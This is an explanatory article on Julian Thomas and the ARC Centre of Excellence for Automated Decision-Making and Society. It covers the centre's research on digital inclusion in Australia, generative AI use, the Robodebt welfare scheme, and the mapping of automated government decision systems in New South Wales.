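# Julian Thomas and the ADM+S Centre: research on automated decision-making and society in Australia

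## Who is Julian Thomas, and what was ADM+S set up to study?

Julian Thomas is an Australian media scholar and a Distinguished Professor in the School of Media and Communication at RMIT University in Melbourne. Since 2019 he has directed the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre funded mainly by the Australian Research Council (ARC), a government body. Automated decision-making (ADM) is technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. It includes both fixed rules that calculate pensions and machine-learning models that rank job applicants. The centre's researchers come from law, the humanities, the social sciences and computer science. They study how such systems work, how they affect the people subject to them, and how governments might regulate them. Teams produce most of this work, and Thomas leads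 some of them, belongs to others, and has no part in many.

### From media history to automation

Thomas trained as a historian at the Australian National University, where he encountered new research that combined history with media and cultural studies. In the Australian Research Council's *Social Sciences Week* profile, he says he has continued to study media because new technologies are often used heavily there before they appear elsewhere in the economy. In the early 2000s he worked on ARC-funded projects about how changes in technology and markets would affect the social aims of telephone and broadcasting policy, such as reaching as many people as possible and sustaining Australian culture. He also helped develop the Analysis & Policy Observatory, an online archive that makes policy research available to readers outside universities.

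Thomas directed the Swinburne Institute for Social Research, also in Melbourne, from 2005 to 2016 and then ran RMIT's Social Change research platform, according to ADM+S's *Prof Julian Thomas*. Since 2015 he has led the team behind the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, a survey-based measure of people's ability to access, afford and use digital technology.

He co-wrote all his main books of these years. *The Informal Media Economy* (2015), with Ramon Lobato, argues that piracy, street markets and other unregulated trade help shape the formal media industries. *Internet on the Outstation* (2016), with Ellie Rennie and four others, looks at small, remote Aboriginal communities. It argues that a network connection alone does not close the digital divide, because cost, social obligations and personal choice also affect whether people go online. *Wi-Fi* (2021), with Rennie and Rowan Wilken,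 is a social history of wireless networking, which spread over radio frequencies that users could share without a licence.

Much of this concerns technology that develops faster than the rules or operates outside them. In ADM+S's *Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2021), a podcast interview from the centre's first year, Thomas lists his interests as the regulation of new technologies, their effects on disadvantaged people, and markets that nobody governs. He says automation brought all of them together.

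### The centre and its seven years

In October 2019, the Australian government announced a grant of A$31.8 million for the centre. Technology Decisions' *Research centre to study ethical autonomous decision-making* (2019) reported that the participating universities and 22 partner organisations would add A$39.3 million in cash and in kind. At the time, Thomas described both "enormous benefits" from automated systems and substantial risks to privacy, security and people's welfare as citizens and consumers.

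The centre began work in mid-2020. *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues, 2023) described a centre of nine universities and more than 80 researchers that focused on news and media, social services, health, and transport. Thomas explained in the ADM+S interview that automation had already gone far and fast in these four areas, so researchers could learn from them what might happen in slower fields. He also thought that similar systems were appearing in all four, while the people building and running them knew little of one another's experience. For instance, a hospital buying software that ranks patients by urgency could learn from a welfare agency that had automated its assessments and then had to deal with the appeals.

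In each area the centre studies institutions, technology, data and people together. Its stated aim is "responsible, ethical and inclusive" decision-making, and it repeats those words in nearly everything it publishes. ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025* defines responsible decision-making as alert to its social consequences, ethical decision-making as following clearly defined rules and principles, and inclusive decision-making as engaging the public and bringing broad social benefits. Two people could accept all three definitions and still disagree about whether a given system meets them.

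By 2025 the centre had 230 members, eight universities and 20 partner organisations. Western Sydney University, which had belonged earlier, was no longer listed. The partners include the Australian Red Cross, the national broadcaster ABC and the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare body. Google Australia and the telecommunications company Telstra are also partners. The centre's researchers study Google's search engine, and Telstra works with the centre on measuring digital inclusion. Companies like these can give researchers access and help them put their work into practice, but they also have a commercial interest in what the research finds.

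The centre's funding runs until 2027, and it is only partly clear what will follow. Some of the work is based elsewhere. RMIT University's *Julian Thomas* profile lists him as a program lead at the Australian Internet Observatory, a research facility with separate national infrastructure funding. In November 2026 two of the centre's chief investigators, Anthony McCosker and Kath Albury, joined a new ARC training centre for AI governance, oversight and assurance, which has five years of funding, according to ADM+S's *Automation and the future of human and planetary health* (2026). The training centre has a narrower scope than ADM+S and does not replace it. It will train specialists and build tools for testing AI in sectors such as defence, health care and finance, whereas ADM+S also studies news feeds, welfare payments and remote communities.

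### What counts as automated decision-making

The centre's fullest definition of ADM comes from its August 2023 submission to a government consultation on AI. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, led the drafting. Thomas was one of 27 contributing authors, and the document warns readers not to assume that each of them agrees with every point. Weatherall and colleagues adapted their wording from a Canadian government directive. It covers five kinds of system, which everyday cases can illustrate:

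- Systems that make a final decision. A lender's website approves a small loan, and no employee looks at the application.
- Systems that make interim assessments on the way to a final decision. Recruitment software scores 300 applications, and a manager later picks from the 20 with the highest scores.
- Systems that recommend a decision to a person. A program suggests that a patient needs a further scan, and the doctor agrees or does not.
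- Systems that guide a person through the relevant facts, law or policy. A benefits officer answers a series of questions on a screen, and the software brings up the rule that applies at each step.
- Systems that automate part of the fact-finding. Software reads the payslips in a mortgage application and works out the applicant's income before a bank officer sees the file.

A person signs off in most of these cases. The definition still includes them because a score or an income figure can determine the outcome well before anyone signs. An officer given the wrong income figure will probably make the wrong decision, however carefully she reads the rest of the file.

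A system counts as ADM whether it applies rules that a programmer wrote in advance or makes predictions with machine learning. The submission gives practical reasons for not building regulation around AI alone. If the law puts duties only on AI, firms have a reason to argue that their products aren't AI, and the submission says that experience with an AI assurance framework in New South Wales suggests this. A system with both "intelligent" and ordinary parts could fall under two sets of rules. Old, simple software can also do great harm. Robodebt, the unlawful Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, used basic technology that was decades old, so a law written for AI would have missed it.

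The definition is too broad to show a regulator where to look first, since it includes software that guides an official through a policy manual, which most modern offices have. A regulator also has to know what a system is for and who is subject to it, which Weatherall and colleagues say matter as much as the technology. They concede in a footnote that ADM does not cover every AI activity that can affect people. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, can mislead or upset a person without deciding anything about them. They still think ADM is a better basis for regulation than AI alone.

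### Thomas on machines and institutions

Thomas describes automated decision-making as a second wave of automation. Industrial machines took over the work of making things, and now machines also make decisions about school grades, loans, insurance or social security. He told the ADM+S podcast that this is already happening and has little to do with the AI of science fiction.

His main worry is about institutions. Societies have built up rules, offices and procedures to manage risk and look after people's welfare, and he argues that automated systems are now taking over some of that work, including setting rules and reviewing decisions. A system might go wrong only once in a million cases, but the consequences for that person can be traumatic and far-reaching. He adds that automated systems are easy to build, but it is hard to avoid mistakes, some of which appear only after a system has been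 running for a while.

Thomas is asking who can find a mistake and correct it. If the same software both makes a decision and replaces the office that used to check it, a lower error rate does not help the person whose case it got wrong. He therefore stresses testing, explanations that people can follow, and review. The one-in-a-million example leaves out how often human officials err, and they may make more mistakes than software does. That is a fair objection to the example, but a weaker one to his larger argument about correcting mistakes.

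He applies a similar standard to media. Search engines, news feeds, content moderation and targeted advertising all determine what people see, and he asks whether public interest journalism remains easy to find. A platform may satisfy its users and advertisers and still serve the public badly. Thomas wants designers to build public interest considerations into these systems.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shifted the discussion to generative AI. In February 2023 the industry and science minister, Ed Husic, asked for rapid advice on the technology, and the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the prime minister, commissioned a report. Thomas co-led it with Jean Burgess, the centre's associate director, Genevieve Bell of the Australian National University and Shazia Sadiq of the University of Queensland. Dela Cruz (2023), in *Generative AI*, counts a further 24 expert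 contributors and seven peer reviewers, so the report is poor evidence of Thomas's own views.

The council wanted to know the opportunities and risks over two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies were doing about them. The report described the "ChatGPT moment" as a public conversation about the role AI should have in Australian society. It also raised questions about whether national planning was adequate, whether existing law was fit for purpose and how geopolitical competition would affect Australia. The office of Australia's Chief Scientist released the report on 1 June 2023, and Burgess said it had helped inform the government's consultation on regulating AI.

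Thomas's personal view of that moment is clearer in *Machine questions* (Thomas, 2023), an essay he wrote four months later for the magazine *Inside Story*. It reviews *Power and Progress*, a history of technology and inequality by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They argue against the idea that better technology automatically raises wages. Between 1000 and 1300, new mills, ploughs and fertiliser roughly doubled English farm yields per hectare, yet living standards seem to have fallen, because landowners could force labourers to work longer and the church took most of the surplus. A modern example is what Acemoglu and Johnson call "so-so automation", such as the supermarket self-checkout, which removes cashiers' jobs and passes the work to customers without making food cheaper.

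Thomas admires the book and shares its focus on who holds power when a technology arrives. As an example, he discusses the deal that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. The writers won terms under which a studio cannot require a writer to use generative AI, and a writer who starts from an AI draft gets the same credit and pay as one who starts from nothing. They did not try to keep the technology out. Thomas notes that the studios may have gained as well, since a script with a human author is safer under copyright law.

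Thomas differs from the two economists on two points. They write mostly about work, while he thinks automation raises a separate problem: when machines make or inform decisions, organisations can bypass laws and controls designed for older methods, on purpose or by accident. Robodebt did this with a very simple system, and he expects greater risks from more complex ones unless institutions adapt. He also found the book's talk of an "AI illusion" premature. The book was largely finished before the latest versions of ChatGPT appeared, and Thomas told readers used to broken promises about AI to take the "surprising capabilities" of large language models seriously. He added that if the technology proved as powerful as many believed, it would do far more than so-so automation, though this leaves open who would gain.

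His statements from 2025 and 2026 are shorter and focus more on people who use AI themselves. In November 2025, when 46 per cent of Australians reported recent use of generative AI, he said in RMIT University's *Digital divide narrows but gaps remain for Australians as GenAI use surges* that people with lower digital skills might benefit less from it while facing more scams, misleading content and invasive data practices. A year later, after the centre's annual symposium, he said that automated systems "now provide health advice" and asked again how to govern them in the public interest, ADM+S reported. A chatbot that gives health advice leaves the decision to the person who asked, so that person's skill matters more than it did in the cases he described in 2021.

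### The Community Panel on AI

In 2026 the centre's researchers at Swinburne University of Technology worked with Telstra to ask a panel of 25 Australians about that skill. The members were aged 19 to 68 and came from varied backgrounds. They took part in workshops and gave written responses. Dominique Carlon, a research fellow, led the panel, and the centre published the results in October.

*Knowing when and when not to use AI* (Nickels, 2026) reports that two thirds of the members had felt pressure to use AI or to avoid it, and two thirds had disagreed with someone about its use. More than half said that AI made information easier to find online. Most no longer trusted themselves to tell whether AI had made or altered an image, a video or a recording. Many were content to have a chatbot explain something, but only some would ask one for advice about health, money or raising children.

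The panel's members put judgement above technical knowledge. The researchers call this "AI discernment", the ability to decide when, how and whether to use AI, and when to reject what it produces. Members also wanted policymakers and organisations to take responsibility for the safety of AI, and public forums where ordinary people could have a say.

Two thirds of 25 people is about 17. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way, and the centre does not present the panel as a random sample. The panel also included no one over 68, although older people use AI least. AAP's *Generation AI young Aussies likely to use chatbots* reported that 10 per cent of people over 75 used generative AI. Almost all members said they would like to attend public events about AI, but this result needs particular caution because they had already agreed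 to spend time in workshops about it. The panel cannot support the centre's headline claim that "people in Australia" hold these views.

A small panel is better at showing how people reason and what words they use. It can also reveal experiences that a questionnaire would not have covered, such as pressure to avoid AI, since surveys of adoption tend to cover only who uses it. The centre plans to use the results in a national study of what people need to live with AI. That study is very likely the *Critical AI Capabilities Index (CAIC Index)*, an ADM+S project with Telstra whose researchers include Carlon and Thomas. The index will measure people's knowledge, confidence and discernment, as well as conditions outside their control, such as cost, safeguards and chances to learn.

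## Who is cut off from digital services, and what do platforms show people who are online?

The planned AI capabilities index is related to an older one, the Australian Digital Inclusion Index (ADII), in which Thomas's team scores people from 0 to 100. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) publishes the national score in *Digital preparedness* (2025) as an indicator of how ready people are to learn and work online. The Productivity Commission, a federal advisory body, uses the index to check whether Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, also called First Nations people, are catching up with other Australians.

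### How the index works

At first the team took its data from a commercial survey by the research firm Roy Morgan. It later designed its own, the Australian Internet Usage Survey, which the Social Research Centre at the Australian National University carries out. The Social Research Centre picks addresses at random from a national register and posts an invitation to one adult in each household. People who do not answer online get a paper questionnaire, because an online-only survey would miss people who are offline. The 2026 round went to 10,849 addresses and offered respondents a voucher worth A$15, according to *The Australian Internet Usage Survey* (Social Research Centre, 2026).

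*Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* (Thomas, McCosker and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 index. For the index, 3,065 people answered the general survey, and the team added 2,805 responses from two surveys of First Nations people, one in remote communities and one mostly in cities and regional towns.

The access score depends on how often people go online, what connection and data allowance they have, and which devices they use. Someone who is online all day on a single prepaid phone scores lower than someone with the same habits who also has home broadband and a laptop.

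To measure affordability, the team calculates what a household would pay for an "ideal internet bundle" of unlimited home broadband plus a mobile service with at least 61 gigabytes a month for everyone aged 13 or over, using the average prices people pay in cities, regional towns and remote areas. The team subtracts this cost from the household's income and converts what is left into a score out of 100. The appendices to the Australian Digital Inclusion Index (2025) put the bundle at A$161 a month for a person living alone. That is 8.2 per cent of income for a single person on less than A$41,600 a year, and 0.9 per cent for one on A$182,000 or more. A couple on the lowest income with four or five children, all over 13, would spend a quarter of their income on it.

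Digital ability measures how well people say they can do tasks in six areas, from opening files and setting passwords to checking whether information is trustworthy and running smart devices. The questions are adapted from an international scale, so the results can be compared with those from other countries. But nobody tests the respondents' skills, so a confident person who falls for scams could score higher than a cautious person who doesn't.

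The three scores count equally, according to the *Digital inclusion gap Data dictionary* from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics agency. In 2025 the national scores were 76.8 for access, 70.3 for affordability and 73.6 for digital ability, an average of 73.6. A person who scores 50 or less is "highly excluded", above 50 but below 61 "excluded", from 61 to below 80 "included", and 80 or more "highly included".

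Averaging can hide a serious weakness in one area when a person scores well in others. For example, a retiree with good broadband and plenty of money might score 85 on both access and affordability but only 15 on digital ability. That person would average 61.7 and count as included, despite hardly being able to use the connection. The overall score also doesn't show what help someone needs, since a person who cannot afford a laptop and a person who is afraid of online banking can have the same score.

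### What changed by 2025

In 2025, 20.6 per cent of Australians were digitally excluded, including 9.2 per cent who were highly excluded. The rate was 66.5 per cent among people aged 75 and over, 63 per cent in the poorest households and 45.2 per cent in public housing. Most excluded people have some internet access. Only 1.8 per cent of Australians had no connection, but another 9.7 per cent had only a mobile service, which usually means less data at a higher price per gigabyte. It is hard to fill in a long government form or attend an online class with only a mobile service.

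Digital ability rose by 8.7 points between 2023 and 2025. Among people aged 75 and over, it rose from 23.3 to 41.5, which Thomas and colleagues attribute to new internet users and digital skills programs. That is plausible, but 18 points in two years is a very large rise for a whole age group. Some of it may be a recovery, since older people's ability had fallen in the 2023 edition, or may reflect greater confidence rather than greater skill.

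The team also says that overall digital inclusion "continues to improve", but the evidence for this is weaker. The access score rose from 72.0 to 76.8. However, the team changed its affordability measure for 2025 to take better account of large households, and it warns that neither the affordability score nor the total can be compared with earlier years. Australians may be better connected and more skilled but find it harder to pay.

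### Generative AI and the "AI divide"

The 2025 index was the first to cover generative AI. It found that 46 per cent of people had used it recently, but use varied widely between groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, 69.1 per cent had used it, compared with 15.5 per cent of those aged 65 to 74. Professionals were more than twice as likely to use it as labourers (67.9 against 31.8 per cent). Use was also below average among people with disability, at 33.9 per cent, and First Nations people, at 36.6 per cent.

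Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues (November 2025) argue in *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows* that these differences amount to a new divide. They expect AI to follow the pattern of the older digital divide, in which people who lack access, money or skills also lose out on services. Confident users will gain at work and in their studies, while people with weaker skills will miss those gains and be easier to fool with deepfakes and scams. A bad experience may then put them off the technology altogether. Thomas is the fourth of five authors, but he made much the same case under his own name. He also told RMIT University that people would need to "keep refreshing their digital skills" as the tools change.

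The survey is good evidence that use is unequal, and better evidence than most surveys provide, because it reached people who would never fill in an online questionnaire. It is weaker evidence of harm, because it did not measure whether users earned more or learned faster, and a labourer who has no use for a chatbot has not necessarily lost anything by ignoring it. One round of data also cannot show whether the gap is growing. Some results run against the older pattern. People who speak a language other than English at home used generative AI more than those who speak only English (58.8 per cent compared with 41.4 per cent), perhaps because it translates well.

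ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) reported in July that 48.6 per cent had used it at least once, which is surprisingly close to the earlier figure. That survey, done in partnership with Google, asked a looser question at a later date, so it should have found many more users if nothing else differed. The two samples probably differ too, so neither figure is much help in measuring how fast use has grown.

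### Twelve remote communities

The general survey reaches too few people in remote Australia to describe them well, so in 2021 the centre and Telstra set up Mapping the Digital Gap, a study of remote First Nations communities. Daniel Featherstone of RMIT is the first author of its 2025 report, *Mapping the Digital Gap*, and Thomas is the third of twelve. Between 2022 and 2024 the researchers made 32 visits to 12 communities, collected 2,063 surveys and held 350 interviews (Featherstone, Ormond-Parker et al., 2025).

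In each place, the project paid a local First Nations partner organisation to employ residents as co-researchers, 44 in all, at academic rates. They carried out surveys and interviews, in local languages where necessary, advised visiting researchers on protocol and checked the reports. Each community received its own results and a plan listing local problems, possible fixes and who might pay for them. In Wujal Wujal in Far North Queensland, the council's former chief executive said the reports had helped the council press for better services and a free community Wi-Fi network.

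The table compares the results with those for the rest of the country.

| | Access | Affordability | Digital ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other Australians | 77.2 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| First Nations people, national | 64.3 | 57.3 | 68.6 | 63.4 |
| First Nations people in the 11 communities visited in 2024 | 34.8 | 59.6 | 54.5 | 49.6 |

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *Snapshot of First Nations digital inclusion* (2025) puts the gap between First Nations and other Australians at 10.5 points nationally, 6.2 in major cities and 22.8 in very remote areas. The ADM+S project page for *Mapping the Digital Gap* still gives an older figure of 7.5 points. The rise to 10.5 does not prove that the gap has widened, because the team has since changed the affordability measure and surveyed far more First Nations people.

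RMIT University's *First Nations Australians twice as likely to be digitally excluded* says that three in four First Nations people in remote and very remote communities are digitally excluded. The exact figure, 73 per cent, covers only the communities in the study. The rate may be similar in other communities, since the average score in very remote areas is 51.1, only 1.5 points higher than in the study's communities.

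Thomas's earlier book on remote Aboriginal communities argued that a network connection alone does not close the divide, and these results support it. Non-First Nations people in very remote areas score 76.9 on access, almost the same as other Australians elsewhere, because satellite broadband is available to them and they can pay for it. Many of them probably live in mining towns or are there for well-paid jobs, so the comparison is not between people in the same communities, but it still suggests that distance is not the main obstacle. The same pattern appears within remote Aboriginal communities, where clinics, schools and police stations quickly took up Starlink, a fast satellite service, but only 1.2 per cent of First Nations households had it by 2024. It cost at least A$139 a month, plus up to A$600 for equipment.

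Most families use prepaid mobile data instead, typically A$39 for 15 gigabytes. In households of eight to ten people, monthly spending on phones and internet rose from A$226 in 2022 to A$407 in 2024. Over the same period, the share of people who cut back on essentials such as food to stay connected rose from 41 to 69 per cent. Yet these communities score higher on affordability than First Nations people nationally. The index assumes that a large household can pool its incomes to buy a good broadband plan, and Featherstone and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure what people actually buy and spend. The score alone can therefore make cost look like a smaller problem here than in the cities.

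Daily internet use in the communities rose from 44 to 62 per cent in two years. In Yuelamu, in the Northern Territory, the share of people online rose from 54 to 80 per cent after the community got a mobile tower. Digital ability in the communities rose by 8.7 points, but it rose by the same amount in the country as a whole, so the gap did not narrow.

In the snapshot, First Nations people aged 18 to 34 score 78.8 on digital ability, about ten points below the score of about 89 for all Australians that age. Their score is five points above the average the snapshot gives for other Australians, but that average covers adults of every age.

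Governments promised equal digital inclusion for First Nations people by 2026. The gap was still 10.5 points in the latest results, so they have almost certainly missed that target.

### What the researchers want done

Thomas and colleagues want governments to support cheaper home broadband for people on low incomes, and to plan and fund it in public housing alongside water and electricity. They say agencies should check whether people with weak digital skills can cope before closing a counter or redesigning an online service, and should keep some phone and face-to-face help. For the same reason, the centre treats digital exclusion as a factor in judging the risks of AI. Thomas and colleagues also want other groups to have the kind of local mentoring that the national Be Connected program offers people over 50, and want targets for the skills that generative AI requires.

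Featherstone and colleagues want remote communities to have prepaid home broadband, cheaper mobile data, donated computers and community Wi-Fi that works inside houses. They want local organisations to lead because needs differ so much. Erub, an island in the Torres Strait, had the highest overall score in the study at 56.1, although mobile coverage reached only three of its 19 villages. Wadeye in the Northern Territory had the lowest, at 39.4.

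The federal government committed A$68 million in its 2024–25 budget to community Wi-Fi, digital mentors, a support hub and better data, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *First Nations digital inclusion*. About A$6 million of that went to the ADII team for more surveys. It is less clear how much each measure helps. Kalumburu in Western Australia was the only community in the study with Wi-Fi inside homes by 2024. Access there rose by 16 points among people aged 45 to 54, which the team attributes mainly to the Wi-Fi, but the community's overall access score fell slightly.

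### Who the survey misses, and who pays for it

When the Australian Digital Inclusion Index team redesigned the index in 2020, it asked charities, libraries, governments and other users what was wrong with it. *Community consultation feedback and outcome* (2020) sets out their complaints and the team's replies. Several wanted data on people in transient housing, but the team answered that the new index would not cover them. This is a serious omission, because a survey that starts from a list of addresses will miss many of the people least likely to have a stable connection. Others asked the team to separate access from accessibility, meaning whether a person with disability can use a service they can reach. The team agreed that its methods could not do this and suggested interviews and other qualitative research. It also promised a survey tool that community groups could use themselves.

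Users were also worried about small samples in the smaller states. To address this, the team combined the survey with census data to estimate a score for each local area, as *How we collect the data* (Australian Digital Inclusion Index) describes. A council's score is therefore partly predicted from the characteristics of its residents. These scores are good enough for finding areas likely to need help, but they are a poor way to judge whether a small local program has worked.

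Telstra's role raises a different problem, because the company funds the survey and sells mobile and broadband services in the remote communities under study. The remedies that the researchers recommend could therefore affect its income. Its chief executive also wrote the foreword to the 2025 report, and two of the report's ten authors work for it. The survey brochure tells households that "This is not market research" and that the results are for all Australians. The team's stronger defence is that the researchers own and control the questionnaire and the data, according to the Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *Case study* (2021). They also publish much of the data, so others can check the findings.

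The reports include criticism of Telstra's industry. Featherstone and colleagues quote a financial counsellor who calls prepaid rates a "poverty premium", and they ask for cheaper plans. The national report is less critical. Its main recommendations are for governments to support discounts and for service providers to keep their counters open, but none is for phone companies to cut the price of prepaid data. There are good reasons to focus on governments, which can reach every low-income household, and nothing suggests that Telstra changed a result. Still, a funder can influence which solutions seem natural without changing any results, even when researchers control the dataset.

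### Search results and advertisements

People with good internet access face a different problem, because they cannot see how the platforms they depend on work. Two people who type the same words into a search engine may get different results, and an advertisement aimed at people in debt may never appear to anyone else. Researchers therefore learn little about search results or targeted advertising by looking only at their own screens.

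The centre studies what platforms show people through data donation, in which volunteers share records of what they see. It has run two such projects using browser plug-ins, the Australian Search Experience for search results and the Australian Ad Observatory for advertising. With records from many people, researchers can compare results for the same search or see which groups get which advertisements. Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024), in *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, say the projects were necessary because independent researchers still find it very hard to study how AI affects what people see. Platforms offer some transparency tools, but the Ad Observatory team found them inadequate. The submission, to which Thomas contributed, calls for better access to data so that policymakers can get advice that does not come from the companies.

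People choose whether to donate their data, which creates a self-selection problem that the ADII's postal survey was designed to reduce. Those who install a research plug-in are likely to be more confident with technology than average, and perhaps more suspicious of platforms. Browser plug-ins also work mainly on computers, so they tend to miss the one in ten Australians who have only a mobile connection. These people are more likely to live in public housing or to have left school before finishing, and they may well see different advertisements from everyone else. Researchers can use donated data to prove that a particular advertisement reached certain people, but the data is much less reliable for estimating how common that is in the whole population.

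The Australian Internet Observatory, where Thomas is a program lead, began extending this work in July 2024. Weatherall and colleagues described a four-year plan to make platforms and automated systems easier to observe. The plan would run into 2028, after the ADM+S Centre's funding ends.

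## What has ADM+S learned from Robodebt and other automated government decisions?

Government agencies also use software that the people affected cannot inspect, and someone who depends on a benefit cannot get it from another provider. Robodebt is the best-known Australian example. The Federal Court declared it unlawful in November 2019, several months before ADM+S began work, so the centre's researchers have mostly asked why it lasted so long and whether something like it could happen again.

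### How Robodebt worked

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink, the federal welfare service.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on a benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore counts A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight she was on the benefit, or A$13,000 in all. It calculates how much less benefit she would have received with those earnings and bills her for the difference.

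Averaging gives the right answer only if a person earns about the same every fortnight. Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that many people on benefits do not, and that the departments already held data showing this. He describes three legal faults: the scheme used averages in place of actual fortnightly income, reversed the burden of proof by making people show that they did not owe the money, and failed to apply the correct standard of proof. The government had no real evidence for its decisions, which made them "irrational" in the legal sense.

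The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. Carney puts the total at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. That settlement included A$475 million in extra compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026.

Before Robodebt, the government also matched tax and welfare records, but staff investigated the mismatches and raised about 20,000 debts a year. The government then removed the staff from the process, and the system raised 20,000 debts a week. An official who looked at the file in the example might have noticed that the job ended before the benefit began.

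A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that welfare decisions need human discretion and judgement, so in some cases a person should make the final decision. It also criticised the piecemeal laws that let agencies automate. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) later counted 46 provisions in federal legislation that authorise ADM, some with safeguards and some without.

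The Commission made two recommendations on automation. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Under this framework, people would have a clear path to review, websites would explain in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated systems, including for fairness and bias.

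### Why the scheme lasted

Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor at the University of Sydney and now an associate investigator at ADM+S, was writing about Robodebt well before the centre existed. In 2018 he argued in a law journal that the debts lacked legal proof, and in 2019 he published an account of how the safeguards had failed.

His 2026 article, published during the centre's years, explains how the government avoided a public defeat. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review welfare decisions, ruled against Robodebt about 210 times at the tribunal's first level, where hearings were private and reasons were not published. The government appealed none of these rulings, which the Royal Commission found was deliberate. An appeal would have led to a public ruling that the government might have had to apply to everyone. Only about one robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.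 The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, left doubts about the scheme's legality out of published reports.

Paul Henman, a chief investigator at the centre, puts less weight on the technology. The subtitle of his 2025 article on Robodebt says it "was not a techno-failure", and Carney groups the article with research on a public service too eager to please ministers. If Henman is right, better software rules would not be enough to prevent another Robodebt. But the culture of the public service does not explain the jump from 20,000 debts a year to 20,000 a week. Besides willing officials, the scheme needed a system that could send debts without their involvement.

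Carney uses a thought experiment to test the reforms made since then. He imagines a new welfare system with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality, so that a court could not simply strike it down. People would have to discover that a computer had made the decision, get it reviewed, and then hope that the agency would fix everyone else's case too.

He thinks the second step has become easier. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in 2024 and can publish anonymised reasons for its welfare decisions. It can also refer systemic faults to ministers, departments and a revived advisory council. But it no longer holds public hearings in welfare cases, so outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish. Nothing guarantees that a department will act on what it learns, especially if a correction would cost the government money it had expected to save.

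For the same reason, he doubts that consultation before launch would catch a scheme like Robodebt. Governments keep large savings measures secret until they announce the budget, and ministers expected Robodebt to save A$4 billion or more. He would instead launch such systems as trials that the government can still change. The finance department would then have to accept that the savings might shrink, which he admits would be a hard political fight.

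Carney also rejects the idea that welfare systems need stronger safeguards only when they carry a high risk. Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, misapplied the rule for pay periods that overlapped two benefit fortnights. The errors were usually small, but they produced at least 100,000 wrong payments. He argues that an assessor could easily have called such a system low-risk. This is a good argument against judging risk by the size of a single error, but a sensible assessment would also count how many people the system affects. Regulators with limited staff need some way to decide what to check first.

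### Mapping automation in New South Wales

Regulators also need to know which systems exist. Henman and Lyndal Sleep, an affiliate of the centre, had worked on an earlier ADM+S project that mapped automation in Australian social services. ADM+S reported that in New South Wales they took on the first stage of a wider project for the state Ombudsman, sending questionnaires to agencies and interviewing selected officials. Weatherall, Henman and colleagues published the results in *Automated decision-making in NSW* (2024). The Ombudsman's office paid for the work, which took place during 2023. Thomas was not one of the eight authors.

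The Ombudsman was interested in particular because Revenue NSW, the state's tax and fines agency, had used an automated system between 2016 and 2019 that issued unlawful and often inaccurate orders to recover debts (iTnews, *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*).

Participation was voluntary. The state had 439 public bodies, and about a quarter took part, according to Cyber Security Connect. IDM's *NSW State and Local Governments on Automation Overdrive* gives the breakdown:

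| | Responded | Reported using or planning ADM | Systems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| State departments and agencies | 77 | 46 | 198 |
| Local councils | 35 of 128 | 14 | 77 |

The total of 275 includes systems still in development. Of the councils' 77 systems, 23 were planned, in development or on trial. City councils were more likely to use ADM, and no rural council reported a specific system.

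The researchers also searched government websites, procurement records and other public sources, and found another 702 possible tools. The true number is therefore very likely well above 275, but adding the two figures would not give it, because an entry in a procurement record may describe software that an agency never used for decisions. The survey also cannot show what share of all agencies use ADM, because agencies with nothing to report or something to hide may have been less likely to answer.

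The systems differed widely in purpose and technology, and every state portfolio used some. In their 2024 evidence to the Senate, Weatherall and colleagues added that agencies were very interested in generative AI but made limited use of it. Some were considering adding predictions to decision processes that were already structured. Others had to decide whether to use AI features that suppliers were adding to software the agencies had already bought. It was not always clear who in an agency knew about a system or was responsible for it.

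This made it hard to say where a system began and ended. For example, a council might take permit applications through an online form that rejects incomplete ones, check the addresses against a database, and send officers a list ranked by urgency. One council could report this as three systems and another as one, while a third might consider it ordinary office software and report nothing. The team therefore called its work a mapping rather than a count. This is also a problem for any law requiring agencies to register their systems, since officials would need to agree on what to register.

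Agencies often said they had tested a system's cyber security, taken internal legal advice or assessed the privacy risks. iTnews reported little sign of outside audits or independent legal advice. Robodebt shows why independent checks matter, because an agency's own officials may have reasons not to look too closely at a system that saves money.

The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, sent the research to the state parliament as a special report in March 2024, along with the NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024), a public list of the systems that agencies had reported. He argued that people are entitled to know what part ADM played in any decision that materially affects their rights or interests. According to FST, he also agreed with the researchers that voluntary reporting would not be enough to keep track of ADM. His office later used the findings in its submission to the Senate inquiry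 on AI. Two of the researchers, Kimberlee Weatherall and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, presented the findings to the state's AI inquiry, according to the University of Sydney's *Ground breaking research informs NSW AI inquiry* (2024).

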